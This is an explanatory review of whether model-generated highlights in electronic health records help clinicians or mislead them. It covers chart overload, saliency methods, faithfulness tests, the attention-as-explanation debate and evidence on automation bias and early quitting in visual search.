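# Highlighting Model-Selected Text in Health Records: Does It Help Clinicians or Mislead Them?

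## Reading health records and what highlighting adds

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. Much of it is free text in which clinicians note their findings, opinions and plans. Some software now highlights the words or sentences in those notes that a model scores as important. This helps clinicians find more when they are looking for something specific, such as past bleeding, though the experiments showing this are small. Highlights offered as the reasons for a model's prediction have not reliably helped clinicians catch wrong predictions. Highlights that link an answer to its source can make a wrong answer look well supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes this danger among physicians using an assistant with citations.

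### Long records, copied text and little time

Chart review means reading a patient's record to find what matters for a decision or task. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured how much text was already in patients' charts at 730,968 emergency visits to one Wisconsin health system. In 2006 the median patient arrived with 5 earlier notes, or 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five had a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. Part of that growth occurred because the electronic record system only went live in 2006, so the first charts had had no time to fill. Even so, reading the median 2022 chart at 250 words a minute would take almost four hours, and the count leaves out laboratory reports, radiology reports and notes from other hospitals. An emergency physician who takes three new patients an hour has 20 minutes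 for all of each patient's care, which leaves a few minutes at most for the chart.

Clinic doctors have more time, but not much. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) analysed usage logs from 200,081 US physicians and found that they spent 5.8 hours in the record for every 8 hours of scheduled patient care, including 1.1 hours on chart review. The logging software stopped counting after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so it probably missed some reading. Doctors take much longer over a hard case when nobody hurries them. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) asked 29 physicians to review three complex patients with records of 997 to 3,050 pages. They averaged 24 minutes and 20 seconds per patient, even with ready-made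 summaries available.

Much of the text in health records is copied. Record software lets an author paste in yesterday's note and can import medication lists and test results automatically. Jesse Wrenn and colleagues at Columbia University compared each note from 100 hospital admissions in 2006 with the patient's earlier notes, counting words as unique only if they matched nothing before. On average, 78% of a sign-out note (the handover a resident leaves for the next shift) duplicated earlier text, as did 54% of a progress note (the regular account of how the patient is doing). The last sign-out note of a stay was 7.3% unique on average and the last progress note 27.7%, according to *JAMIA: EHRs uniqueness decreases over average admission time* in the trade outlet Health Imaging.

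Later studies measured duplication in other ways and reached similar figures. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) looked for exact runs of ten words in 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Duplicates made up 50.1% of the text, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, counted sentences without new information in the notes of 500 transplant patients and found 68% in inpatient notes and 61% in outpatient notes. Because the measures differ, comparing the studies cannot establish a trend.

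Copied text takes time to read and can also put patients at risk. In Payne, Keller and colleagues' *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (2021), physicians compared pairs of consecutive hospital notes and judged that about one in five carried some risk from copied text, none of it major. One plan still read "will obtain MRI" although the same note already included the results. Zhang and colleagues describe a worse case, in which staff spent four days copying forward a line that said the patient would receive heparin to prevent clots. Nobody ordered the preventive treatment, and the patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lung. A tool that highlighted every mention of heparin would have highlighted that line on all four days.

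Doctors cope by reading selectively. In *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of ten hospitalists, doctors who look after hospital inpatients, as they read three electronic notes, and compared what they had looked at with their simulated verbal handover of each patient. The doctors spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" section, which gives the note writer's assessment and next steps, and they read it very slowly. They read medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even where those sections held more text. Only 9% of their handover content came from outside the Impression and Plan.

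Skipping the other sections may be sensible, since the plan condenses them, and a study of ten readers and three notes is too small to settle whether the skipping did any harm. But the section that doctors read most carefully is also one where old text accumulates. Payne and colleagues found that the assessment and plan took up about 500 of the 886 words in an average progress note, largely because writers copy the previous day's version and add to it. Laursen, Pedersen and colleagues found in *Doctors Identify Hemorrhage Better during Chart Review when Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that doctors looking for bleeding without any aid overlooked 39% of the mentions in a test record.

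### Three uses of a highlight

The argument for highlighting is that if clinicians are going to skim anyway, colour can steer their eyes to the right lines. The colour is usually based on a saliency score, a number that a method assigns to a word or sentence to estimate how much it matters to a model's output or to a task. The software may show the scores as a heat-map, with darker shades for higher scores, or mark everything above a cut-off in one colour. The colour's meaning depends on how the highlighting is used. The table shows an invented note about a patient on apixaban, a blood thinner, marked up in three ways.

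| Sentence in the note | Search highlight (topic: bleeding events) | Explanation highlight (prediction: readmission within 30 days) | Source highlight (summary line: "Apixaban on hold") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Day 4 of pneumonia, now on oral antibiotics. | | "pneumonia" (pale) | |
| 2. Two black, tarry stools overnight. | whole sentence | | |
| 3. Nosebleed last winter needed packing. | whole sentence | | |
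| 4. No bleeding at the cannula site. | | | |
| 5. Lives alone; third admission this year. | | "lives alone" (medium), "third admission" (dark) | |
| 6. Hold apixaban today, repeat blood count at noon. | | | "Hold apixaban today" |

A search highlight marks text that a model classes as relevant to a stated topic. A clinician can check whether the text is relevant to that topic by reading the marked sentence. For example, Laursen and colleagues built a Danish tool that puts a yellow background behind each sentence its model classes as describing a bleed. The topic can also be information that is new since the last note, which Zhang and colleagues set out to detect.

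An explanation highlight marks the words said to have driven the model's prediction. A clinician cannot confirm that by reading the note. "Lives alone" looks like a sensible reason to expect a readmission (its plausibility) whether or not the model used it (its faithfulness). Leaving the black stools unmarked is not necessarily a mistake either. They are a possible sign of bleeding in the gut and the most urgent thing in the note, but they may have had no weight in a prediction about readmission. A clinician who takes the dark shade to mean "important for this patient" has misread it.

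A source highlight marks the passage from which a summary sentence or an answer is said to come, so the reader can compare the two. Emén and colleagues gave their physicians summaries with links of this kind, which opened the original note. A physician had written most of those summaries, and the participants opened an average of 2.9 links per review. Source highlights are weak when the passage supports only part of a claim. If the summary line had read "Apixaban on hold because of a nosebleed", the mark would still fall on sentence 6, and a hurried reader would see the first half of the claim confirmed and might accept the second half without checking it.

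### Missed text and misplaced trust

Sensitivity and precision measure how well a search highlight works. Sensitivity is the share of relevant sentences that the tool marks, and precision is the share of marked sentences that are relevant. In the invented note, a crude tool that marks any sentence containing the letters "bleed" would mark sentences 3 and 4. Sentences 2 and 3 describe a bleed or a likely one, and the tool marks only one of them, so its sensitivity is 50%. One of its two marks is wrong, so its precision is also 50%. The black stools are unmarked content, which is relevant text that the tool failed to highlight. Real tools also miss relevant text because their vocabulary is limited. *Curation of a Cardiology Interface Terminology for Highlighting Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that marking only the terms in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical dictionary, leaves large portions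 of the relevant detail unmarked.

Lowering the cut-off for marking a sentence generally raises sensitivity but lowers precision. The best detector of new information in Zhang and colleagues' tests had a sensitivity of 87% and a precision of 62%, so it missed 13 of every 100 new sentences, and 38 of every 100 marks were mistaken. Whether a mark was mistaken is partly a matter of judgment, because the four medical students who labelled the notes agreed only 68% of the time about which sentences held relevant new information, and a resident physician settled the rest.

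Precision also depends on how rare the topic is, which high accuracy figures can hide. The Danish bleeding model had a sensitivity of 93.7% and correctly left 98.1% of irrelevant sentences unmarked. But the 566 admissions in Laursen and colleagues' evaluation contained 4,413 sentences about bleeding and 421,798 about other things. At these rates, the model would make about 4,100 correct marks, 280 misses and 8,000 false marks, so only about a third of the highlighted sentences would concern a bleed. A doctor who would otherwise face all 426,000 sentences would still have much less to read. The 280 misses are the more serious worry, because nothing on the screen shows that they were missed.

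Whether misses and false marks do harm depends on the reader. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the clearest clinical measurement in that review comes from X-ray images, not text. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and its errors were frequent by design, so the size of the drop will not carry over to a hospital ward. It is harder to dismiss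 the finding that experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong. With highlights, this can be easy to miss, because the doctor may simply skip a passage that the tool wrongly left unmarked. Anchoring means staying too close to the first piece of information seen, and it can happen even when the tool makes no error. If a doctor notices the nosebleed in sentence 3 first, they may attribute a falling blood count to it and give the black stools too little weight, even though both sentences are correctly highlighted.

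### Four things that "help" can mean

Highlighting might shorten chart review, make the clinician's findings more complete, or make the resulting decision correct more often. It might also lead to appropriate reliance, in which the clinician follows the tool when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. A tool can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

Time and completeness diverge most easily. A doctor who reads only the highlighted passages finishes sooner but, with the crude tool above, never sees the mention of black stools. Completeness and correctness can also diverge, partly because so much text is copied between notes. Ten notes may mention the same bleed, and a doctor who found only six of those mentions would reach the same verdict. Laursen and colleagues concede that their own participants may have judged the patient's bleeding history correctly despite the sentences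 they missed.

Users' impressions cannot replace any of the four either. In *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019), 23 residents and fellows read notes with the sections in different orders. They were fastest when the assessment and plan came first, about a minute faster than with the traditional order, but they rated the traditional order as slightly less work.

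Reliance needs its own measure because overall accuracy can rise even when physicians give up correct answers for a tool's wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician switched to the tool's answer, out of those where the physician was initially wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the physician kept their own answer, out of those where the physician was initially right and the tool was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. For example, a doctor alone might be right in 60 of 100 cases and the tool in 80, with 10 cases that only the doctor gets right. If the doctor adopts every answer the tool gives, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and relative AI reliance is 100%, but relative self-reliance is zero because the doctor gives up a correct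 answer for each of those 10 patients.

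## How highlights are computed and whether they reflect the model

Two tools can highlight the same sentence for different reasons. One may have matched it against a medical dictionary, while the other worked backwards from a risk score to the words that raised it. The method determines which of the three uses the highlight can serve and how anyone could check it.

### Ways of choosing what to mark

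The most direct way to compute a search highlight is to run a classifier on each sentence. Developers label example sentences as relevant or irrelevant to a topic and train a model on them. The tool then highlights every new sentence that scores above a cut-off. Laursen and colleagues' bleeding tool works this way.

Software can highlight a record by looking up each phrase in a list of medical terms and marking every match, without predicting anything about the patient. *Curation of a Cardiology Interface Terminology for Highlighting Electronic Health Records* built its list from the heart-related branches of SNOMED CT, then added abbreviations, drug names, numbers, negations such as "no", and 1,000 common English verbs. It made longer entries by joining neighbouring terms ("high" and "TSH" became "high TSH") or attaching a neighbouring word that was not on the list ("flexible sigmoidoscopy").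 A small neural network, trained on 63,533 accepted and 46,138 rejected phrases, was then used to find more entries, bringing the total to nearly 77,000. Such a list suits search highlights on a very broad topic, such as anything clinical in a heart patient's note, but it does not rank the matches.

A large language model can also pick the passages. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, gave Google's Gemini 2-Flash a hospital note and a diagnosis code and asked for the text that supported the code. The model's quotations sometimes differed from the note's wording, so the team wrote a program to locate them in the note. This method suits search highlights and source highlights. But if a model writes a summary sentence and picks a supporting passage afterwards, the passage shows only that the record contains support for the sentence,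 not that the model based the sentence on it.

Methods for computing explanation highlights start from a prediction, and many use attention weights. Neural networks process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. An attention layer gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the weighted average of these lists to the rest of the network. Colouring the tokens by weight produces a heat-map with almost no extra computation. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of this kind that predicts diagnosis and procedure codes from discharge summaries of hospital stays. The model computes separate weights for each of about 8,900 codes, so the same summary gives one heat-map for heart failure and another for pneumonia.

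Deletion-based methods need no access to the model's inner workings. The simplest removes one word, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many different sets of words, fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting predictions, and uses the weights as saliency scores. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) applied LIME to a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care admission notes. They marked words that pointed to death in one colour and words that pointed to survival in another. A related method, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and measure how much each feature, treated as a player, contributes to the output (*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, 2024).

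LIME and KernelSHAP run the model many times to produce each explanation. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) consider them unsuitable for diagnosis coding because they use too much computing power. A note in diagnosis coding runs to about 2,000 words and can have a dozen codes, each needing its own explanation.

Gradient methods avoid most of the repeated runs. They calculate how much the prediction would change if a token's numbers changed slightly. One version, input × gradient, multiplies that rate of change by the token's numbers. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the rates along a path from a blank input to the real one. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) noticed that attention and gradient methods tend to make different mistakes, so they multiplied the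 two scores. A token needs a high score from both to stand out in the resulting method, AttInGrad.

Attention, deletion and gradient scores all describe a model's behaviour, so they suit explanation highlights and not searches for facts about the patient.

### How the cut-off changes the picture

Most scoring methods give every word a score, so someone has to decide how many words to highlight. Hou and Wang highlighted the 30% of words with the highest attention weights. In a 1,000-word note, that means 300 highlighted words, whether the prediction depends on five words or 500. If words must instead reach a fixed minimum score, sometimes none do. When Edin and colleagues used attention to explain a standard coding model, 21.1% of the explanations were empty, compared with 3.0% for AttInGrad.

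A small change in the cut-off can change what the model appears to rely on, even though the model itself stays the same. In the invented note from the previous section, a slightly higher cut-off would remove the colour from the pale "pneumonia", and the readmission risk would seem to rest only on the patient's circumstances and history.

Human preferences also affect what gets highlighted. Beckh and colleagues point out that even the "unsupervised" systems, which learn without examples of marked evidence, used such examples to set the cut-off for highlighting. They also recommend colouring whole words, because a method that scores tokens may mark only the "pirin" in "aspirin".

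### Testing a highlight by deleting text

People can judge plausibility by looking, but faithfulness calls for an experiment on the model. The two standard tests remove text and compare the new prediction with the original, writing p for the probability that the model gives:

- comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlights)
- sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlights alone)

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of readmission as 0.80. Removing the marked text lowers the prediction to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Given only the marked text, the model predicts 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, as in this example, where the prediction depended heavily on the marked words and hardly at all on the rest.

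Comprehensiveness and sufficiency mean little without the length of the highlight. Marking the entire note would give a perfect sufficiency of zero without showing which words mattered. Researchers therefore often remove words one at a time in order of their importance scores and average the changes in the prediction. They start with the highest-scoring words for comprehensiveness and the lowest-scoring words for sufficiency.

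Removing words can also change a model's prediction because the remaining text is unlike the whole notes it was trained on, even if the missing words did not matter. Deleting "No" from "No bleeding at the cannula site" creates a false finding. Researchers can replace words with a neutral placeholder instead, but not every model has one. The language model GPT-2 does not, so Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used an end-of-text marker in *Normalized AOPC*.

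Repetition can have the opposite effect and make comprehensiveness misleadingly low. If ten notes mention the same bleed and the tool marks only one, deleting that mention may change nothing because nine remain. Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero even though the model uses mentions of the bleed. Li and colleagues may have seen this effect in PLM-ICD, a coding model first trained on medical text. Removing the words with the highest attention weights hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt an older model, and they suggest that PLM-ICD recovered the codes from the remaining text. A low score could equally mean that attention had picked the wrong words, but the other test makes that less likely. On just 200 tokens, or 11–16% of the text, PLM-ICD's precision fell by only 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for the full set.

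Scores depend on the model even when the highlight is perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two toy models that each add up four features, which can stand for four words. Model A gives the words weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while Model B gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both predict 1.0 when all four words are present, and each word's true contribution is its weight. The table shows how far the prediction falls as words are removed, starting with the most important.

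| Words removed | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model A scores worse only because it uses more words. Real networks differ in the same way. On one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. The 0.45 in the readmission example is just as hard to interpret on its own.

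Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared different models on such raw scores. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order of removing words, which they did only for texts of up to 12 words. A faster search approximates the limits for longer texts, but they excluded texts over 512 tokens. Discharge summaries in coding research are much longer, averaging about 1,500 words or more.

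### The dispute over attention

Attention weights became a popular form of explanation before researchers had tested them much. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting single words. They also checked whether different weights would have changed the prediction, first by shuffling the weights at random, then by searching for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction practically unchanged.

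*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises findings that attention did not correlate consistently with other measures of word importance, and that many alternative attention weightings led to similar predictions. If two heat-maps colour different words but fit the same prediction, it is hard to present either as the reason for that prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had produced the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones for every text, whereas a trained network must use one set of parameters to produce the weights for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that adversarial attention performed less reliably than learned attention, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*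 (2022). Another survey, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), reports their view that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the dataset, the model and the meaning of "explanation". Attention can help if a plausible explanation is enough.

The type of task also seems to matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to extend the adversarial method. The attempt produced alternative weights for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Diagnosis coding and risk prediction are classification tasks, so Jain and Wallace's objection still applies to them.

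Neither title holds as a general rule. Attention weights carry some information about what a model uses, but a heavy weight does not prove that a word mattered. In a recent example from outside medicine, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested language models that were told not to use a particular word. Where the word was otherwise very likely, its share of attention was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model obeyed. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate which information the model uses.

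Edin and colleagues' work on coding suggests one reason for the mismatch. They trained the same model ten times from different random starting points. Attention often gave high weights to punctuation and formatting marks, but how often varied greatly between runs. Runs where this happened more produced less plausible and less faithful highlights. The researchers suspect that the network's earlier layers store information about the surrounding words at the position of a comma or bracket, and that the final attention layer reads it from there. Training doesn't fix where this information is stored, so the location can differ between runs.

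The marks on "of" and "with" that irritated clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey may have a similar cause. The finding is also a problem for hospitals, because retraining a model on the same data could change a patient's heat-map while barely changing the prediction. Raw attention should therefore not be displayed as a model's reasons unless it has passed deletion tests on that model.

### Tests in diagnosis coding

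Most clinical tests of explanation highlights come from medical coding. Hospitals assign standard codes to each stay, largely for billing, and a professional coder can point to the text that justifies a code. Researchers can then compare a model's highlights with that text.

Mullenbach and colleagues asked one physician to judge explanations for 100 predicted codes. For each code, the physician saw a four-word phrase from each of four methods, with five words of context on either side, without being told which method had chosen it. The physician selected the phrases that adequately explained the code and could label some "highly informative". For "foreign body in main bronchus", attention selected a passage about a bronchoscopy that found a large mucus plug, and the physician labelled it highly informative. For systolic heart failure, attention selected a passage about a leaking mitral valve,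 but the physician chose "pump systolic dysfunction" instead, which a simpler model had selected. The team concluded that attention finds meaningful explanations. But the physician could judge only plausibility, meaning whether a phrase suited the code, and could not tell whether the model had used the phrase.

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) replaced one-off ratings with a reusable answer key, the first public dataset of its kind. Professional coders marked the evidence for each code in records from 302 hospital admissions. *Code Like Humans* (2025) reports that the annotators' agreement on inpatient records was 0.97 out of a possible 1, but this was measured after disagreements had been settled.

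Beckh and colleagues found inconsistencies in the answer key, which consists of evidence marked by human coders. One team had marked just enough evidence to justify each code, while another had marked all the evidence in a subset of the records. The second team's marks should therefore include the first team's, but they did so for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same notes.

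Edin and colleagues found that attention in a standard coding model picked up 37.7% of the tokens that coders had marked, with a precision of 35.9%. AttInGrad raised these figures to 42.5% and 40.7%. Training the model directly on coders' marks brought attention to about the same level as AttInGrad, but required expensive annotation.

AttInGrad also outperformed attention in the deletion tests. The team reports that its full system, which pairs AttInGrad with a differently trained model, outperformed the system trained on coders' marks. That result compares different models, which Edin and colleagues themselves warn against in *Normalized AOPC*, so the comparison between highlighting methods on the same model deserves more weight.

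The marks look better if they only need to direct a coder to the right part of the note. Beckh and colleagues tested two of the same group's models on 61 discharge summaries with 586 pieces of coder-marked evidence. The better model marked at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, although exact matches were much rarer. When a model's marks did not overlap with the coders' at all, about half still matched the evidence in meaning, for example by marking a second mention of the same disease.

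Some of the other marks are harder to classify as right or wrong. For hypertension, a model marked "ACE", for the ACE inhibitors that lower blood pressure, and for shingles it marked the antiviral drug acyclovir. A coder should not accept a drug as the main evidence for a diagnosis, since doctors may prescribe it for something else. The model may well have relied on the drug, however. If so, the mark is faithful but implausible, and a method tuned to produce marks that coders find plausible would hide a weakness they need to know about. Edin and colleagues argue more generally that when a model is wrong or relies on irrelevant text, an explanation can look plausible only if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

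These evaluations also leave out wrongly predicted codes, the cases that matter most for over-reliance. Beckh and colleagues' 586 cases all involve codes that human coders had assigned, because the coders had marked no evidence for any others. The better model predicted the code in only 374 of these cases, but its highlights for the other 212 still counted in the evaluation. At work, a coder would see only the predicted codes, including the wrong ones. The models were also more likely to have missed a code when they marked fewer words for it, so a short highlight is not reassuring.

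Language models select passages closer to those people mark as evidence than attention does. Li and colleagues had medical professionals annotate 150 newer discharge summaries, marking about 36 passages per document, compared with 14 in MDACE. They compared each method's output with the annotations word by word, using F1, which is high only when both precision and sensitivity are high. Gemini 2-Flash scored 37.3%, PLM-ICD's attention 8.8%, and matching to SNOMED CT 6.1%. The SNOMED CT score is probably too low because its codes did not always match those in the records.

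The attention result may partly reflect the cut-off, since the method marked 200 tokens and the annotators marked only about 13 per code. But attention still scored far below Gemini, 12.0% against 31.4%, when it marked 50 tokens and the comparison covered only the 50 most common codes. Some of Gemini's errors seem to be departures from the annotators' conventions, since adding examples from five annotated notes to its instructions raised its score for hypertension from 32.2% to 66.4%.

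Gemini was given a code and searched for supporting text, so its passages, though highly plausible, cannot show why a separate model chose that code. Li and colleagues ran deletion tests only on the coding models' attention, not on these passages. Software that displayed the passages as the coding model's reasons would mislead the coder.

### What tests without readers cannot show

None of these tests timed clinicians or measured clinical decisions, which matters most when developers infer a benefit for readers. The cardiology terminology marked 74% of the words in 500 test notes, compared with 35% for SNOMED CT alone. From this, *Curation of a Cardiology Interface Terminology for Highlighting Electronic Health Records* infers a time saving of 26%, the share of words left unmarked. The inference assumes that clinicians skip every unmarked word, read the marked ones at their usual speed, and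 lose no time jumping across gaps or going back to check.

The developers checked 20 test notes by hand and judged that the terminology had marked about 98% of the relevant details, and that about 84% of the details it marked should have been marked. They had first added any SNOMED CT terms that appeared in the test notes but were missing from the list, which made the task easier. It is less clear that so much highlighting can guide a reader's eye. Even an internist who marked 15 notes by hand highlighted 68% of the words on average, and between 52% and 82% in individual notes. Discharge notes are already summaries, so this may be a fair estimate of what matters in them, but it leaves little to skip. The developers concede that over-highlighting reduces the time saved.

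In *Improving Large Language Models Summarization by Highlighting Discharge Notes*, the same group (Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues, 2025) tested its highlights by having GPT-4o summarise 15 notes with and without them. Summaries of the highlighted notes were 96% complete on average, 8% higher than those of the plain notes, and contained fewer errors. Clinicians may not benefit in the same way, since they can tire, skip text or misread what a colour means.

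Deletion tests also cannot predict how a reader will respond to a highlight, because their scores do not depend on who reads it. Suppose a readmission model reacts strongly to the phrase "third admission this year", even when a doctor has copied it from last year's note. A faithful highlight would give that phrase the darkest shade, exposing the model's flaw, and could score well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A doctor who knows the phrase is out of date might then discard the risk score, but one meeting the patient for the first time might trust the score more, because repeated admissions are a sensible reason to expect another.

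## What theory predicts about time saved and content missed

Research on attention and automation covers how readers respond to highlights, which tests on models leave out, and it predicts two opposing effects. Highlights should help because readers have limited attention, but they may also mislead because people search unmarked text less carefully. A short formula shows when each effect is larger.

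### Why marks should help

A clinician with a few minutes and hundreds of notes will read only a fraction of them. The argument for highlighting is that text selected for the patient should be more useful than text chosen by habit, such as the latest plan. Guo and Spiess (2026) model this argument mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm sees every feature of a case and reveals a limited number to a person, who guesses the rest from general knowledge and then decides. They ran the model on data from about 1,500 homes, each with 44 characteristics. When the algorithm could reveal up to ten, choosing them separately for each home cut the loss, a measure of the person's error, by more than half compared with always showing the same ones.

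Showing the ten chosen characteristics even worked better than showing all 43 apart from the price. Highlights in health records probably cannot match that. The algorithm in the model has all the information, including the price, so it can leave out true facts that would mislead, but a tool that highlights a record does not have the right diagnosis. Another advantage applies better to health records, because a highlight can only pick out text that exists, whereas a generated summary can include a made-up finding.

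The model also has two kinds of reader. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and ignores why the algorithm chose them. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also learns from what was left out. If a search for bleeding leaves a sentence unmarked, for example, this reader infers that the sentence is probably not about bleeding. Sophisticated readers always do at least as well as naive ones in the model, but they must have the rule right, and a doctor who assumes that a readmission heat-map marks everything urgent has it wrong. Guo and Spiess recommend designing highlights for naive readers, because highlights designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones very badly.

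### The highlighting paradox

Donald Fisher and Kay Tan's 1989 paper *Visual displays: The highlighting paradox* dealt with a puzzling result from early computer screens. Hicks (2007), in *Highlighting Validity and Placement of Risk Information*, traces the result to an experiment by Gomberg. People searched for a target digit among four others, and they took longer when a digit blinked, was boxed or appeared in reversed colours than when all five looked alike.

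When Fisher and Tan tested highlights that were valid (on the target) half the time, people found the target no faster with colour than with plain digits, and blinking and reversed colours were slower than colour. This is odd because counting the checks predicts a saving. Someone who checks five digits one at a time, in random order, reaches the target after three checks on average. Someone who always starts with the highlighted digit needs one check if the highlight is valid. If it is invalid, they need 3.5 on average, which is one wasted check plus 2.5 among the remaining four. With half the highlights valid, the average is 2.25 checks. By this count, highlighting should save time whenever it is valid more than one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

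One explanation is that people do not fully trust the marks. In Hicks, Fisher and Tan's second experiment, every highlight was valid, yet performance depended heavily on how valid people expected the highlights to be, so even perfect highlights may go partly unused. *Fast Learning in a Simple Probabilistic Visual Environment*, by Tamborello and Byrne, reports that people took 602 milliseconds to respond when the red digit was always the target, about twice as long as the paper's model predicted for someone who looked straight at it. In a second experiment, Tamborello and Byrne changed the share of valid highlights partway through without warning, and people adapted quickly. It is uncertain whether doctors would revise their trust in a tool as fast, since the students in the experiment saw the right answer within a second or so on every trial.

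Results from more realistic screens are more encouraging. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested highlights on Space Shuttle displays in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*. According to Hicks, valid highlights helped on the existing screens but made no difference on screens with a better layout. In Hicks's own test, people searched for risk keywords on drug companies' web pages. Valid highlights made them faster and more accurate, and misplaced ones did no measurable harm. Long, repetitive notes resemble the poorly laid-out screens, so highlighting could save more time in them than in a row of five digits.

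### Stopping too early

In the digit task, people know there is exactly one target and can search until they find it, so a misplaced mark mainly slows them down. A doctor doesn't know how many sentences about bleeding a record contains and has to decide when to stop reading. If a mark leads the doctor to stop sooner, they can miss relevant content.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested this with 163 people, most of them online. Participants looked for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. For one group, a red circle marked the T in 75% of those images and an L in the rest. A second group saw circles that marked the T 25% of the time, and a third group saw no circles.

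The reliable circles raised the share of Ts found from 63% to 78%. But when a circle fell on an L, people in that group found the T only 42% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had no circles. They also gave up sooner on images that had a circle but no T, after 3.3 seconds instead of 4.4. The group with unreliable circles still found 62% of the Ts that the circles missed, so the more accurate tool caused people to miss more of what it left unmarked.

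Human-factors researchers call poor monitoring of an automated system complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that it arises when several tasks compete for attention, as they do for a doctor on a busy ward. Experts show it too, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but this may be too pessimistic. Moher and colleagues cite a later experiment in which telling people to ignore the marks reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. That instruction is of little use to a hospital that wants its clinicians to use the highlights. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI models rarely make errors, and so fail to catch the few that occur.

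### A formula for what a reader finds

The benefit and the harm fit into one expression. The share of relevant sentences that a reader finds is

s·h + (1 − s)·c·u

- s is the tool's sensitivity
- h is the chance that the reader notes a relevant sentence that the tool has marked
- c is the share of unmarked text that the reader still reads
- u is the chance of noticing a relevant sentence in text that the reader does read

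The first term covers marked sentences and the second covers unmarked content. In the letter experiment, the reliable circles had s = 0.75 and h = 0.89, and the reader's success rate without a correct circle (c·u) was 0.42. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.89 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.77, close to the 78% observed. This arithmetic does not prove a theory of attention, but it shows how the total can rise while the second term shrinks. If people noticed Ts in the areas they searched as well as the unaided group did (u = 0.63), they searched only about two-thirds of the image (0.42 ÷ 0.63).

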